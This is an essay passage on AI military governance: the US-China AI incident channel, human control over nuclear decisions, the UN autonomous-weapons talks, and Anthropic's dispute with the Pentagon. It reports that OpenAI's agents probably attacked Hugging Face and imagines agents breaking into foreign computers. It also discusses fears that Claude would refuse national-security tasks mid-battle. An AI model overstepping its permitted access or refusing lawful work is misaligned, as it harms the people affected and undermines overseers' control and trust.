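In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are closely matched, although the White House writes "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI incidents". Neither announcement defines an incident. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, but he described it as still being established, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

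Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Warnings could still be slow, because a government can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI needed nine days to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

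After the first few minutes, a call could still stop a crisis from growing. In the strait, B could tell A that no minister had ordered the missile. A might not believe it, because a government that had planned the attack would say the same. B could make the message more convincing by switching off the battery's radar or pulling its boats back, but either step would leave B more exposed if A struck anyway.

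Two sides can easily check whether a communication channel between them works, because each knows whether the other answers. But either side may choose not to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

#### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House's account was narrower. A president who launches after AI software reports an attack has still made the decision, but if the report was wrong, the result could be the same as if the software had launched the missiles itself.

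Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that a person makes the nuclear decisions. Both will probably keep their promise to leave those decisions to people anyway, because their leaders already want to hold on to that power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that voters would punish a democratic leader who handed nuclear decisions to AI, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up important decisions. The promise is more likely to fail if a government fears that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. It also doesn't cover conventional forces, which might start the crisis.

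#### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years drafting an instrument. A group of government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

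The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The UN convention works by consensus, so any one of the three can block a text. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one without them, but that treaty wouldn't bind the forces most likely to confront each other at machine speed.

The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would not have applied to the machines in the strait, which attacked a radar, a drone, a boat and a ship. Restrictions on where and for how long weapons may act could have helped. But inspectors would struggle to enforce them, because wreckage may not show what limits had been programmed into a drone.

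#### Suppliers' terms

Companies can refuse to let armed forces use their AI in certain ways, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon in a dispute that became public in February 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not back down over concerns that the Pentagon could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the administration labelled it a supply-chain risk.

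Two courts applying different rules have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's actions. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep the label, remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

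The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. A refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed, so this is a serious objection to letting a supplier set the limits. A rival such as China couldn't rely on those limits either, because it can't inspect the Pentagon's software to see whether they still apply, and the Pentagon can buy from a company that doesn't impose them.
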